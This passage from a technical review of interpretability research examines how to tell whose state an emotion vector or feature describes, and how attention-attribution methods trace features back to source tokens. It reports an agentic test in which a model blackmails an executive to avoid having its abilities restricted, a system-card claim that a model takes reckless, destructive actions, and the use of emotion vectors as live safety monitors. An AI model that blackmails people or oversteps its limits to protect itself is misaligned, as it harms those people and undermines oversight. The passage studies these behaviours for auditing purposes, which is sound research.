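The closest test of this question in a large model comes from Anthropic. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tested whose emotions those representations describe. They used what they call emotion vectors rather than SAE features. Each vector is a direction for one of 171 emotion words, which they found by averaging the model's activations over many stories.

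Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories, 12 on each of 100 topics for every emotion, without naming the emotion. The researchers averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token on. If $\bar{h}_e$ is the mean over all 1,200 stories about emotion $e$, the emotion vector is

$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar{h}_{e'}$$

They then removed the directions that explain half the variance in emotionally neutral dialogues. The activation at position $t$ is the projection of the model's vector $h_t$ onto $v_e$. Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

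Like an SAE feature, an emotion vector has a single activation at each token, which doesn't identify whose state it describes. Reading it as a description of that token's entity can therefore be wrong for the same reason. The effects of sparsity don't carry over, because an emotion vector has a positive or negative activation at every token. Averaging over stories about many different people also removes most of what is specific to one character. An SAE might split an emotion into several features, so the correlations below don't estimate how SAE features behave.

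### The user's words and the assistant's reply

When a user shares good news and the assistant congratulates them, both express happiness, so an active "happy" vector could describe either one. To separate the two, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differs from the one the researchers expected in the assistant's reply. In one, a user has just put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended. In another, a user complains that the last answer was a waste of time.

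The emotion vectors at the full stop near the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with those at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The "loving" vector rose substantially at the colon in all eight cases, whatever the user had expressed.

They then had the model write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the activations over those tokens. These averages had a correlation of 0.87 with activations at the colon and 0.59 with activations at the user's full stop. Like the newline before the second line of a poem, the colon can hold information about later words, and an emotion vector active there mostly describes the coming reply. The user's emotion still partly predicts the reply's, given the correlation of 0.59, and the two probably overlap more in ordinary conversations because the researchers chose these prompts for contrast.

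An emotion vector that is active on the user's own words does not necessarily describe the user either. In another pair of prompts, the user feels "really great" and has no more pain after taking Tylenol, and asks for help getting more of it. The dose is a safe 1,000 mg in one version and a life-threatening 8,000 mg in the other. Early layers show no clear difference between the versions at the digit that differs. In later layers, the "terrified" vector is already more active for the larger dose within the user's message, and the difference peaks at the colon.

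Under the bound reading, the activation would mean that the user is terrified, but the user is delighted and unaware of the danger. Sofroniew and colleagues attribute the activation to the model's assessment of the situation. It could also be partly a prediction, since alarm is likely to follow a message like this, or the vector could act as a context feature for medical emergencies. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but none of them implies that the user is terrified.

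### Separate directions for the two speakers

To find out how the model keeps two speakers apart, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and gave each speaker an emotion at random, for example an excited human and a melancholy assistant. Because the two emotions varied independently, the researchers could average the same tokens in two ways, by the emotion of whoever was speaking or by that of the other party. This gave four vectors for each emotion:

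| Tokens averaged | Sorted by the emotion of | Role |
|---|---|---|
| User's turns | the user | present speaker |
| Assistant's turns | the assistant | present speaker |
| User's turns | the assistant | other speaker |
| Assistant's turns | the user | other speaker |

The two present-speaker vectors were very similar, and so were the two other-speaker vectors. But the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly orthogonal. The emotion vectors from the stories were closer to the present-speaker vectors.

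This looks much like the echo features that Wattenberg and Viégas predicted, and both directions could likewise be labeled "anger". Someone who tracks only the story-based "angry" vector would largely miss the direction for the user's anger while the assistant is replying. Low activation of that vector during the reply is therefore weak evidence that the model no longer represents the user's anger.

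The directions represent roles rather than particular characters. Replacing the labels "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" produced very similar vectors. The researchers found no significant directions specific to the assistant, but did not rule them out. The same "angry" direction can therefore describe the user in one turn and the assistant in the next, and an interpreter needs the turn markers to tell which. Dai and colleagues' grid has the same limitation because it records only an owner's place in the order.

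The other-speaker directions also partly overlap with the present-speaker directions. Sofroniew and colleagues compared several of them with all the present-speaker vectors. The closest matches for an angry other speaker were "sorry" (a cosine similarity of 0.36), "guilty" (0.34) and "docile" (0.33). For a nervous other speaker they were "impatient" (0.33), "grumpy" (0.32) and "irritated" (0.30). Adding the vector for an angry other speaker while the model answered a plain greeting made it apologize. So a direction that tracks the user's anger seems to include some of the assistant's likely reaction to it.

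Across all 171 emotions, intense emotions in one speaker tended to accompany calmer ones in the other (r = −0.47), while pleasantness was nearly uncorrelated between speakers (r = 0.07). The synthetic dialogues may have exaggerated these links, because the model that wrote them may have been better at portraying pairs of emotions that it predicted would occur together.

### Who is in pain

Replications in open models have mostly omitted these speaker experiments. For example, Hong's *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (2026) covers only the first part of the study, in Llama 3.1 8B. A separate experiment bears more directly on whose state a direction describes. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a representation of pain in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

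The researchers first examined SAE features in three models and found that those labeled "pain and suffering" often encoded spurious concepts. They then took the mean activation on sentences about physical, emotional and social pain and subtracted the mean on control sentences, including ones about fear, anger and bodily sensations.

They applied the resulting direction, which they call the pain axis, to 420 short conversations. In some, the user insults the model, rejects its work or threatens to shut it down. In others, the user is grieving, injured or in crisis, and the rest are neutral. They read the activation at the last token before the reply. The table gives the averages in standard deviations from the mean of all 420 conversations.

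| Conversation | Pain | Fear | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the model | +0.43 | +0.16 | +0.23 |
| The user's suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 | +0.29 |
| Neutral | −0.35 | −0.74 | −0.79 |

Conversations in which the user had a broken arm or a kidney stone produced the lowest pain reading of all 21 categories, at −1.43. Every reading comes from the token before the reply, but the pain direction responds to what happens to the model, while the fear direction responds more to what happens to the user. The token's position is therefore not enough to identify whose state an activation describes. A high fear reading there could describe the user's fear or a worried reply.

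The wording of the conversations explains only part of the difference. Tagliabue and colleagues rewrote 60 conversations so that the user directs the same words at themselves, turning "You're an idiot" into "I'm an idiot". For insults, the pain reading fell from +0.58 to +0.12, while the fear reading fell only from +0.59 to +0.38. The comparison is imperfect because users who berate themselves may also seem to be suffering, which alone would lower the pain reading.

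The direction could concern the model itself, the assistant character, or whoever speaks next. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers swapped the roles so that the assistant said every line, and read the activation where the user was about to reply. Harm to the user now scored +0.46 and the assistant's suffering −0.52, almost the same as before. They also gave the next speaker nine identities, including Marie Curie and a talking teapot, and harm to that speaker scored between +0.57 and +0.60 every time.

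Presenting each conversation as dialogue between two characters in a book the user was writing shrank the gap between harm and suffering to 22% of its original size. In this setup, the model was neither the target of the words nor one of the characters.

These results suggest that the pain direction describes whoever has just been addressed and is about to answer, which would match the speaker roles in Sonnet 4.5. Tagliabue and colleagues don't consider this settled, because they could not tell whether the models took on the characters. Harms that only an AI can suffer, such as a shutdown, also scored slightly lower when the next speaker was a human or an object, which gives some support to the view that the direction is tied to the model or its assistant character.

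### The search for a lasting record

A person who receives terrible news stays sad while talking about something else. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a direction that would represent a character's emotion at every token the character speaks, whether or not the emotion affects the words. If such a direction existed, a researcher could read the character's emotion at any of those tokens.

They generated texts in which an introduction states how a speaker feels, then trained a classifier to identify the emotion, out of 15, from the activations during that speaker's turns. Guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. On a tenth of the data that they had set aside, the results were:

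| What the speaker does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion | 71.3% |
| Hides it behind another emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story with a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

The researchers suspect that the classifier learned quirks of the training texts, even though these figures suggest it found the lasting record. When they ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents, the activations were very low, and the passages with the highest activations had little discernible emotional content.

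The way the researchers made the texts supports this suspicion. For most conditions, a language model wrote the speaker's words from instructions that included the true emotion, so traces of that emotion may have entered the text. For the neutral topics, the researchers added an introduction to existing dialogues. Those dialogues could not contain such traces, and accuracy was about half as high. It was still well above chance, but the introduction states the emotion outright, and attention could have carried that information forward.

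The model might still store a character's lasting emotion in a form that a linear classifier can't detect. Sofroniew and colleagues also suggest that it may keep the information at earlier positions, where attention can retrieve it later. Models seem to do the same with Alice's city, leaving the information at the token "Paris" until they need it. The model may therefore still represent a bereaved character as sad even if a "sad" feature is inactive while the character talks about football.

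The same texts produced a set of directions that would be easy to mislabel. For example, averaging over dialogues in which a speaker conceals anger gave a vector whose top tokens under the logit lens are words for anger. But in ordinary text, the vector was most active where someone says they are not angry, or that everything is fine, in a situation that would anger most people.

A label such as "hidden anger" would be too strong. When the researchers added the corresponding vector for fear, a character whose life was under threat said he was not afraid of anything. They conclude that these vectors represent the deflection of a plausible emotion rather than an emotion the character keeps inside. In a further test, adding the vectors had little effect on how often the model resorted to blackmail, though one might expect real hidden anger to increase it.

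### When a person is mentioned again

One of Sofroniew and colleagues' experiments does support the bound reading. They wrote 16 texts, each of which describes two people with different emotions and then refers to both people again. Such a text might read, "Alice is calm but Bob is nervous. I sat next to her, and he stood by the door."

At a later reference to one person, such as "her", the vector for that person's emotion had low activation in early layers and higher activation in later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model had evidently used the pronoun to retrieve that person's emotion. In the example, an interpreter who found "calm" at "her" in a late layer would therefore be right to attribute it to Alice.

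This result depended on the text having already stated the emotion. At the first "Alice", causal masking would have blocked that information. The activation also had to come from a later layer, because early layers mostly follow the words themselves. In a test with negation, a user wrote that they were *not* feeling a certain emotion. In early layers, the vector for that emotion was about as active at the emotion word as when the user did feel it. It dropped to almost zero only in late layers, so an early-layer reading would attribute to the user the emotion they had denied.

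Sixteen short texts, each with two people and two explicitly named emotions, are also an easy test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models track who has what less precisely in the middle of long lists, and nobody has shown that models avoid this problem with emotions.

### Reading emotions in an audit

Researchers who audit a model often plot a feature or emotion vector along a transcript and look for peaks. If "desperate" or "deceptive" is high where the assistant misbehaves, it may describe someone else in the dialogue, so the peak alone does not show that the assistant was desperate or knew that it was deceiving someone.

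A transcript from Sofroniew and colleagues shows how a reader could attribute a feature to the wrong character. In a test for blackmail, an AI assistant called Alex reads company emails and learns that an executive named Kyle is about to restrict its abilities and is having an affair. The "desperate" vector stays near its baseline during a news item and praise from the chief executive. It rises sharply at an email in which Kyle begs a colleague to keep the affair secret, and is high again when Alex notes that it has seven minutes left and decides to threaten Kyle. The two peaks look alike on a plot, although the first is about Kyle and the second is plausibly about Alex.

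Averages over a whole transcript combine activations on Kyle's pleas with activations on the assistant's own text. Across six versions of the scenario, each run 50 times, those with more blackmail also had higher "desperate" activations, even on the prompt alone. Since the prompt includes Kyle's pleas, the correlation on the prompt may show only that some versions contain more desperate emails. The activations at the colon and in the assistant's own reasoning are better evidence about the assistant. Adding the "desperate" vector throughout one scenario raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, so the vector can affect behavior, but this does not establish whose desperation it represents at a given token.

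Reading only the assistant's tokens excludes Kyle's email but does not settle whose state a feature describes. When a user asked for a monologue by a fictional AI that develops its own goals, the "guilt" vector was active throughout, which fits the fictional character. When another user asked whether it is safe to mix cocaine and alcohol, the "afraid" vector was active as the assistant listed the health risks, and the fear fits the danger to the user.

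Such cases seem to be common. Sofroniew and colleagues also applied some of their vectors to transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which it attempts tasks and receives rewards. In the transcripts with the highest activations, most of the activity came from emotional text that the task called for, such as role-play, or from material in the prompt. They also found more interesting examples, such as the "panicked" vector activating when a computer interface stopped working, but they present these as selected examples.

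They nevertheless suggest using emotion vectors as live monitors, so that strong desperation or anger triggers extra checks. This could work as a first filter, since a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary review. But a monitor that covered all tokens would also react whenever a user pasted in an email like Kyle's, so its alarms would not measure how often the assistant itself was desperate.

### What the system cards conclude

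Developers now use these methods in system cards, the reports they publish about new models. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured emotion vectors on 450 questions about the model's circumstances, such as how it feels about a conversation ending. Anthropic took the measurements at the token before the reply, as a signal of the reply's emotional content, and compared them with measurements on prompts in which a user expresses mild distress. The sadness measurement was 0.043 lower for the questions about the model than for the prompts from distressed users, whereas rewording 90 of the questions positively lowered it by only 0.007.

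Anthropic acknowledges two possible explanations for the gap. The model could represent its own situation less negatively than earlier models did, or it could represent the users' distress more negatively. To distinguish between these, Anthropic added a set of high-effort tasks as a second comparison. "Joy" was about as high for the questions about Mythos Preview's circumstances as for those tasks, whereas in earlier models it was much higher for the tasks. Anthropic took this as evidence for the first explanation.

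The card also contains evidence that reading a text and preparing a reply can involve different emotions. When researchers positively rephrased a question about conversations ending, the activations became more positive while the model read the question, but at the token before the reply they were about equally positive for both versions. An audit that averaged activations over the question would have measured the effect of its phrasing.

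Anthropic then compared the emotion vectors during the replies with emotion labels another language model assigned to the text. The correlations ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion was. In some replies, the vectors indicated negative emotions that the labels did not include. Most of these replies described an emotion without expressing it, so the mismatch need not mean that the model was hiding something. In one, Mythos Preview wrote about something like resistance that was "Not distress exactly", and the depression vectors were two standard deviations above their average.

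SAE features for fake smiles, hidden struggles and performative behavior were also active in some replies. Anthropic noted that they were active around the model's own words about "performing contentment", and concluded that they "do not obviously indicate anything beyond a literal reflection of the text context". An auditor using the bound reading could have reported that the model was concealing its feelings.

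The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 makes a stronger claim. The model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and the card says interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". Finding a wrongdoing feature active during such an action would not be enough to support this, because the same feature could be active when the model reads a rule against the action or describes somebody else's misconduct. It would be useful to compare the feature's activity during the same action in two nearly identical transcripts, one in which the user has authorized the action and one in which the user has forbidden it.

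## Tracing a feature back to its source positions

When a "Paris" feature activates at "Bob", its label does not show whether the city came from the model's weights or from an earlier token. But an attention layer adds up contributions from individual positions, so researchers can calculate how much of the activation came from each position.

### Splitting an activation by position

The residual stream is an awkward place to start because it mixes the outputs of all the earlier layers. Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on attention outputs, which contain only what one layer's heads read from the text so far. For GPT-2 Small, they trained one SAE for each of the 12 layers. Depending on the layer, an average of 3 to 21 features were active at each position, and they could interpret about 80% of the features they sampled. When they replaced a layer's attention output with the SAE's reconstruction,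 the model kept between 76% and 99% of the benefit it normally gets from that output.

Let $\alpha^h_{ts}$ be the weight that head $h$ at position $t$ gives to position $s$, and let $v^h_s$ be the value vector that the head computes at $s$. The head's output is the weighted sum of these values. The SAE receives the outputs of all the heads side by side, so feature $i$ has a separate set of encoder weights, $w_{i,h}$, for each head. Leaving out the biases, the feature's activation before the ReLU is

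$$f_i^{\text{pre}}(t) = \sum_h w_{i,h} \cdot \Big(\sum_{s \le t} \alpha^h_{ts}\, v^h_s\Big) = \sum_{s \le t} \sum_h \alpha^h_{ts}\,\big(w_{i,h} \cdot v^h_s\big)$$

Each term is an attention weight multiplied by the encoder's reading of a value vector. Summing the terms over all heads gives the direct feature attribution (DFA) for each source position, and summing them over all positions gives the DFA for each head.

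Suppose that in "Alice lives in Paris. Bob", a single head supplies the whole activation of a "Paris" feature at "Bob":

| Source position | Attention weight | Encoder's reading of the value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice" | 0.10 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| "lives" and "in" | 0.04 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| "Paris" | 0.20 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| Full stop | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| "Bob" | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

The contributions add up to 1.10. The full stop gets three times as much attention as "Paris" but contributes about an eighth as much, so a plot of attention weights would point to the wrong token.

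Something similar happens in real models. Many heads put much of their weight on the first token of a text, which is called an attention sink. In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) took three heads in GPT-2 Small that copy a name to the end of a sentence and measured how closely the value from each source position matched the direction of the head's output, where 1 is a perfect match. Over ten prompts, the average was 0.93 for the name and 0.08 for the start-of-text token.

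DFA treats the attention weights as fixed, which researchers call freezing the attention. In the table, it attributes 0.03 to "Bob", the amount that came through that token's value vector. The query at "Bob" also helped set the weight of 0.20 on "Paris", but DFA attributes nothing to "Bob" for that. Although "Paris" contributes 1.00, removing it wouldn't necessarily lower the activation by exactly 1.00, because the head would then distribute its weights differently.

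### Repeating the trace

The activation at a source position is itself a mixture of information from that token and earlier ones. If an earlier layer has copied information about the city from "Paris" to the full stop, a later head may read it there, and DFA will correctly attribute the feature to the full stop.

Kissane and colleagues studied the prompt "So Dave is a really good friend isn't". They took the strongest attention feature in layer 10 at the last token and split its activation by source position. The word "is" contributed 0.52, "friend" 0.31, "Dave" only 0.11 and the start-of-text token −0.27. When they traced the information at "is" further back, they found a layer 2 feature that is active on words following "Dave". The model had evidently carried information about Dave to the last token through "is", but an interpreter who stopped at the first split would link the feature mainly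 to a verb.

They call the repeated procedure recursive DFA. An SAE for the residual stream first rewrites the vector at the source position as a sum of features $a_k d_k$, plus a bias and an error. If $W_V^h$ is the matrix that head $h$ uses to compute values, the contribution of residual feature $k$ through that head is

$$\alpha^h_{ts}\, a_k\,\big(w_{i,h} \cdot W_V^h d_k\big)$$

This leaves out the normalisation before the attention layer, whose scale the method also freezes. The method next splits residual feature $k$ into contributions from earlier layers. If an attention layer contributed a large part, the procedure repeats from a feature in that layer's SAE.

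In "Amanda Heyman, professional photographer. She", the trace goes from a feature at "She" back to "anda", the last token of "Amanda". The contributing residual features at that position include one for "Amanda" and one for names ending in "anda". This is good evidence that the feature at "She" draws on information about the person the pronoun refers to.

The "Dave" example also shows how incomplete a trace can be. The largest single contribution at "is" came from the SAE's error, at 0.13, ahead of the strongest feature at 0.07. This error is the part of the vector that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so it has no label. The researchers then traced one of the features at "is". An MLP contributed the most to that feature, 3.14 compared with 2.61 for the attention layer they followed. Recursive DFA has to stop at an MLP because the MLP's activation function is not linear. The route through "Dave"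 is real, but most of the information at "is" may have come by routes that the method could not follow.

### Before or after "and"

Attention-output SAEs have corrected an established account of how a model works. Given "When John and Mary went to the park, John gave a ball to", GPT-2 Small completes the sentence with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had traced this to several groups of attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" is a repeat and write a signal about where the name first appeared. Others carry the signal to the last position, where it steers the final group of heads away from "John", which then copies "Mary" to the output. Wang and colleagues called the signal positional but could not determine what it encoded.

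Kissane and colleagues removed the SAE features in layer 5 one at a time and found three that noticeably affected which name the model chose. All three are active on repeated words, but they differ in whether the word first appeared before or after "and". This suggested that the model records where the first "John" is relative to "and" rather than its position in the sentence.

The researchers tested this without the SAEs. They wrote prompts with different names and added filler at the start and between the two mentions of John, so that only John's position relative to "and" stayed the same. They then copied the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" from these prompts into the original run. On a scale where 0% means setting those outputs to zero and 100% means leaving them alone, the model kept 93% of its preference for the right name. When the only change was replacing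 "and" with "alongside", it kept 43%. Other replacements ranged from 29% for "including" to 68% for "plus", so the signal may depend on how clearly the text presents the names as a pair.

A feature at the second "John" therefore describes the position of the first "John" relative to a neighbouring word, and the model uses it to find Mary. A reader would not guess either fact from a list of labels at "John". DFA helped interpret the feature by highlighting the earlier occurrence in its top examples, but the evidence that the model uses the feature came from removing and replacing activations.

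### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found a way past the MLPs. They replace them with a cross-layer transcoder, the kind of dictionary that revealed the planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. With attention and normalisation frozen, everything between two transcoder features is linear. If the source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, the edge from it to a later feature $t$ is

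$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the routes from the directions that $s$ writes to the direction that $t$ reads, including those through attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its activation before the threshold. An attribution graph therefore extends DFA to the whole model, from the input tokens to the output.

Even for short prompts, these graphs can have millions of edges, which is too many to read in full. The researchers keep about a tenth of the nodes, which loses about 20% of the behaviour that the full graph explains. They also add an error node at every layer and position for what the transcoder failed to reconstruct. An error node affects later nodes but has no inputs, so a trace that reaches one ends there.

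In a test model with 18 layers, about 61% of the influence on the output ran from the input tokens without passing through an error node. Error nodes can be concentrated at the tokens an interpreter most needs to explain. When a user asked for malware in randomly capitalised and misspelled words, nearly all the nodes at those words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not determine what had activated the refusal features at the start of the reply. Progress since then has been gradual. The transcoder in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) raises the share of influence that avoids error nodes by 0.04 over a layer-by-layer version with the same number of active features.

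The graph describes a substitute for the model, so it might show routes that the model doesn't use. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the original model and measured the effect on later features. The measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs. When they changed activations in both the substitute and the original, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over more layers. Short sections of a graph are therefore more trustworthy than long chains.

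Because attention is frozen, the graphs also don't show why a head attended to a particular position. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph has an edge from the "Sally" features at the first mention directly to the output. That edge is accurate, but it doesn't show why the model copied this word rather than another.

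### Head loadings and QK attributions

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing information in two steps. The method first finds the attention heads that carry an edge, then explains where those heads attend.

In a graph of transcoder features, a single edge can combine many routes. If two features are three attention layers apart and each layer has 12 heads, a route can pass through any one head or none in each layer, which gives $13^3 = 2{,}197$ routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers, so each edge passes through at most one attention layer. However, edges through the MLPs are then no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt in question.

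For a source feature with activation $a_s$ and direction $v_s$ at position $p_s$, and a target feature with activation $a_t$ and direction $v_t$ at position $p_t$, the part of the edge that goes through attention is

$$\sum_h a_s a_t\,\big(v_t^\top O_h V_h\, v_s\big)\,\text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

where $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the value and output matrices of head $h$. Each term in the sum is that head's loading on the edge. The expression in brackets measures how strongly the head turns the source feature into the target feature, and the last factor is the attention weight.

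QK attributions explain that weight. Before the softmax, which converts scores into weights, a head's score for a pair of positions depends only on the vectors $x_q$ at the querying position and $x_k$ at the attended one. Replacing both vectors with their SAE features gives

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a^q_i\, a^k_j\,\big(v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices, and $a^q_i$ and $a^k_j$ are the feature activations at the two positions. Every term in the sum belongs to one pair of features, so researchers can list the pairs that raised the score most and those that lowered it.

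Kissane and colleagues had made a similar calculation for one route in GPT-2 Small. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variation in the attention score from the last position to the second name, while all the terms involving an SAE error explained about 15%. These pairs raised attention to the name after "and" if the repeated name had come before "and", and lowered it if the repeated name had come after.

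The score for one position doesn't fully explain its attention weight, because the weight also depends on the scores of the other positions. Suppose a head divides its attention between "Paris", with a score of 4, and "Rome", with a score of 2. "Paris" gets a weight of 0.88. If the score for "Rome" rises to 5, the weight on "Paris" falls to 0.27, although its own QK attributions haven't changed. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for every position, but they have to look for the important competing positions by hand.

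### Aunt Sally

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carried "Sally" to the second "Aunt". Their QK attributions suggest that they attended to "Sally" because they tend to attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular.

The second reason works only if the token "Sally" carries the information that it is an aunt's name. Kamath and colleagues traced this information to attention heads at the "Sally" position that read from the first "Aunt". These heads' attention scores came mainly from "first name" features at "Sally" combined with features at "Aunt" for titles that precede a name. The "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" therefore came from "Aunt" but describes Sally, so the bound reading would be right in this case.

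To test the explanation, the researchers reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" for the heads with high loadings, about 3% to 10% of all heads. They did this only when calculating the attention scores, so the information the heads could copy stayed the same. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. The researchers suspect that so many heads are necessary because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending to the name. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, fewer than half as many heads were enough to change the prediction.

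A variant with "Aunt Mary Sue" shows that one attention score can have several independent causes. When the model continues the second "Aunt Mary", features for "Mary" interact with features for "token after Mary" at "Sue". Separately, features for an aunt's name interact with one another. A trace that stopped at the first plausible pair of features would miss some of the causes.

In another prompt, a feature's source is a word with the opposite meaning. When asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), the model answers "grand" (large), and the graph has edges from "small" features to "large" ones. Kamath and colleagues found that a limited set of heads carries these edges, and that "opposite" features on the query side help direct them. Suppressing the "opposite" features made the model predict French synonyms of "small".

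### The yellow banana

A source position may also provide input to opposite features on different prompts. Kamath and colleagues asked the model to answer yes or no to whether the color of a banana is yellow. It answered yes, and when they replaced "yellow" with "red", it answered no. The first answer depended on a feature for plausible properties of things, and the second depended on one for discordant statements. Both features got strong input from "banana", and the features at "banana" that supplied this input did not differ in any way that explained the result.

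One set of attention heads, which the researchers call concordance heads, carried the edge in the yellow version, and another set, the discordance heads, carried it in the red version. "Yellow" on the query side combined with "banana" on the key side to raise the scores of the concordance heads and lower those of the discordance heads. "Red" had the reverse effect. Each set also has its own output matrices, so the concordance heads turn the information from "banana" into "plausible", while the discordance heads turn the same information into "discordant".

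The researchers then edited the input to the queries in the yellow version, adding a "red" feature and reducing a "yellow" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from yes to no. Even a single head could change the answer if they scaled its output enough. Turning a no into a yes took a stronger intervention, perhaps because several heads check different aspects of a statement and all must find a match.

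The same heads distinguished a correct sum from an incorrect one. The concordance heads attended more strongly from "23" to the second number in 18+5=23, and the discordance heads did so in 18+6=23. The features that determined the scores responded to numbers five apart, and the researchers found no clear sign that the model calculated the sum first.

DFA alone would identify "banana" as the source in both versions and attribute almost nothing to the color, because the color acted through the query. Each feature describes whether the color fits the banana, rather than describing bananas or the color at the position where the feature is active. An interpreter can learn this only by looking at both the query and key sides of the attention score.

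Errors limit QK attributions, as they do the other methods. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, QK attributions showed that the model attends to the right option partly because of "correct answer" features at "1945". Moving those features to another option changed the model's answer. But the researchers could not fully trace how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

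### Features spread over several heads

All these methods divide the movement of information among the model's own heads, which are not always natural units. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested this with multitoken transcoders. Each feature activates at the source, is moved by a fixed mixture of heads, and produces an output at the destination. An interpreter can therefore see both ends of the movement, whereas an attention-output SAE has activations only at the destination.

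When the researchers restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. The features also more often linked tokens with no apparent connection. Jermyn and colleagues describe this work as preliminary, but it suggests that many units of attention are spread over several heads. For such a feature, any one head's attention pattern could mislead someone interpreting it. Multitoken transcoders also reuse the original model's attention patterns, so they don't explain why a head attends where it does.

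He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace the whole attention layer. Their substitute, Lorsa, has about 6,000 small heads per layer for Pythia-160M, of which 64 are active at a token. Each small head writes in only one direction, so its activation at position $t$ is a single number that splits by source position:

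$$z_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, v_s$$

This resembles DFA, except that a single attention pattern accounts for the whole activation, even when several original heads contribute to it. About 25% of the small heads correspond to a unit that the model spreads over more than one original head. One of them, which predicts "you" by repetition, draws almost equally on two original heads.

He and colleagues also show how several features with the same source can together describe it more precisely than any one of them does. When Llama-3.1-8B reads "36+62=", three small heads active at the equals sign read from the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. None of these features describes the equals sign, and an interpreter who didn't know their sources could not tell which of the two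 numbers they concern.

*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) announced a public tool that draws attribution graphs with both transcoders and Lorsa heads. The tool works with the small open model Qwen3-1.7B and lists the pairs of features that led each Lorsa head to attend from one position to another. An interpreter can trace content and attention in the same graph, but replacing both MLP and attention layers adds another source of reconstruction error.

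### Tracing without a substitute model

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr et al., 2026) uses the original model and accounts for competition between positions. For a given head and pair of positions, the method splits the vectors into the parts that each earlier component wrote along each direction the head reads. It then removes the most influential parts one by one, recalculating the softmax each time, until the attention weight falls below a threshold, and gives the removed parts as the explanation.

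Accounting for the competition made the explanations much smaller. For the task with the repeated name, the average graph for Gemma-2-2B had 215 edges. The researchers' earlier method, which used a linear approximation, averaged 7,086 edges and identified the parts less precisely.

The results for GPT-2 Small partly agree with those of Kissane and colleagues. When "Jack and Kelly" is followed by a second "Jack", four heads tag "Kelly" with a signal that a language model labeled "second item in a parallel pair". A matching signal at the last word then leads a later head to attend to "Kelly". If the names come in the other order, the same head relies on more general signals about sentence structure.

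These labels deserve some caution. The researchers' test only separates meaningful labels from noise, and by that test 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small and 31% in Gemma-2-2B. The method also cannot trace what caused an MLP to write a signal.

That gap affects the graph for Gemma-2-2B's completion of "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". An MLP writes a signal at "is" that leads a head to attend to "Dallas" for geographical associations, and the head brings "Austin" to the last position. The graph shows that the information about Austin came from the token "Dallas", but not how the MLP came to write that signal.

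Chen and colleagues' method traces credit for a prediction back through the MLPs, using a single run of the original model and no interventions. It starts from the output and divides the credit among the components that contributed to the prediction, then divides each component's share among its own inputs, until all the credit reaches the input tokens. At an attention head, the credit can go back through the queries, keys and values.

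The researchers tested this on 100 prompts with a repeated name in GPT-2 Small. The best version gave the most credit to the correct name on 97% of prompts, compared with at most 21% for versions that followed only the keys. It also distinguished two mentions of the same name. When they traced the model's score for the repeated name, the first mention got 22.2% of the positive credit and the second got 7.3%. In similar texts without a repeat, a name in the second position got 23.9% of the credit for its own score.

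But there is more than one reasonable way to divide the credit, and the correct name's average share ranged from −0.1% to 39.9% depending on the rule. Among the versions that followed all three inputs, it ranged from 30.7% to 39.9%. Chen and colleagues tested only this one task, whose mechanism was already well understood. Their method describes what the model computed on a given prompt and does not show what it would have done if the prompt had been different.

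### From a source to an owner

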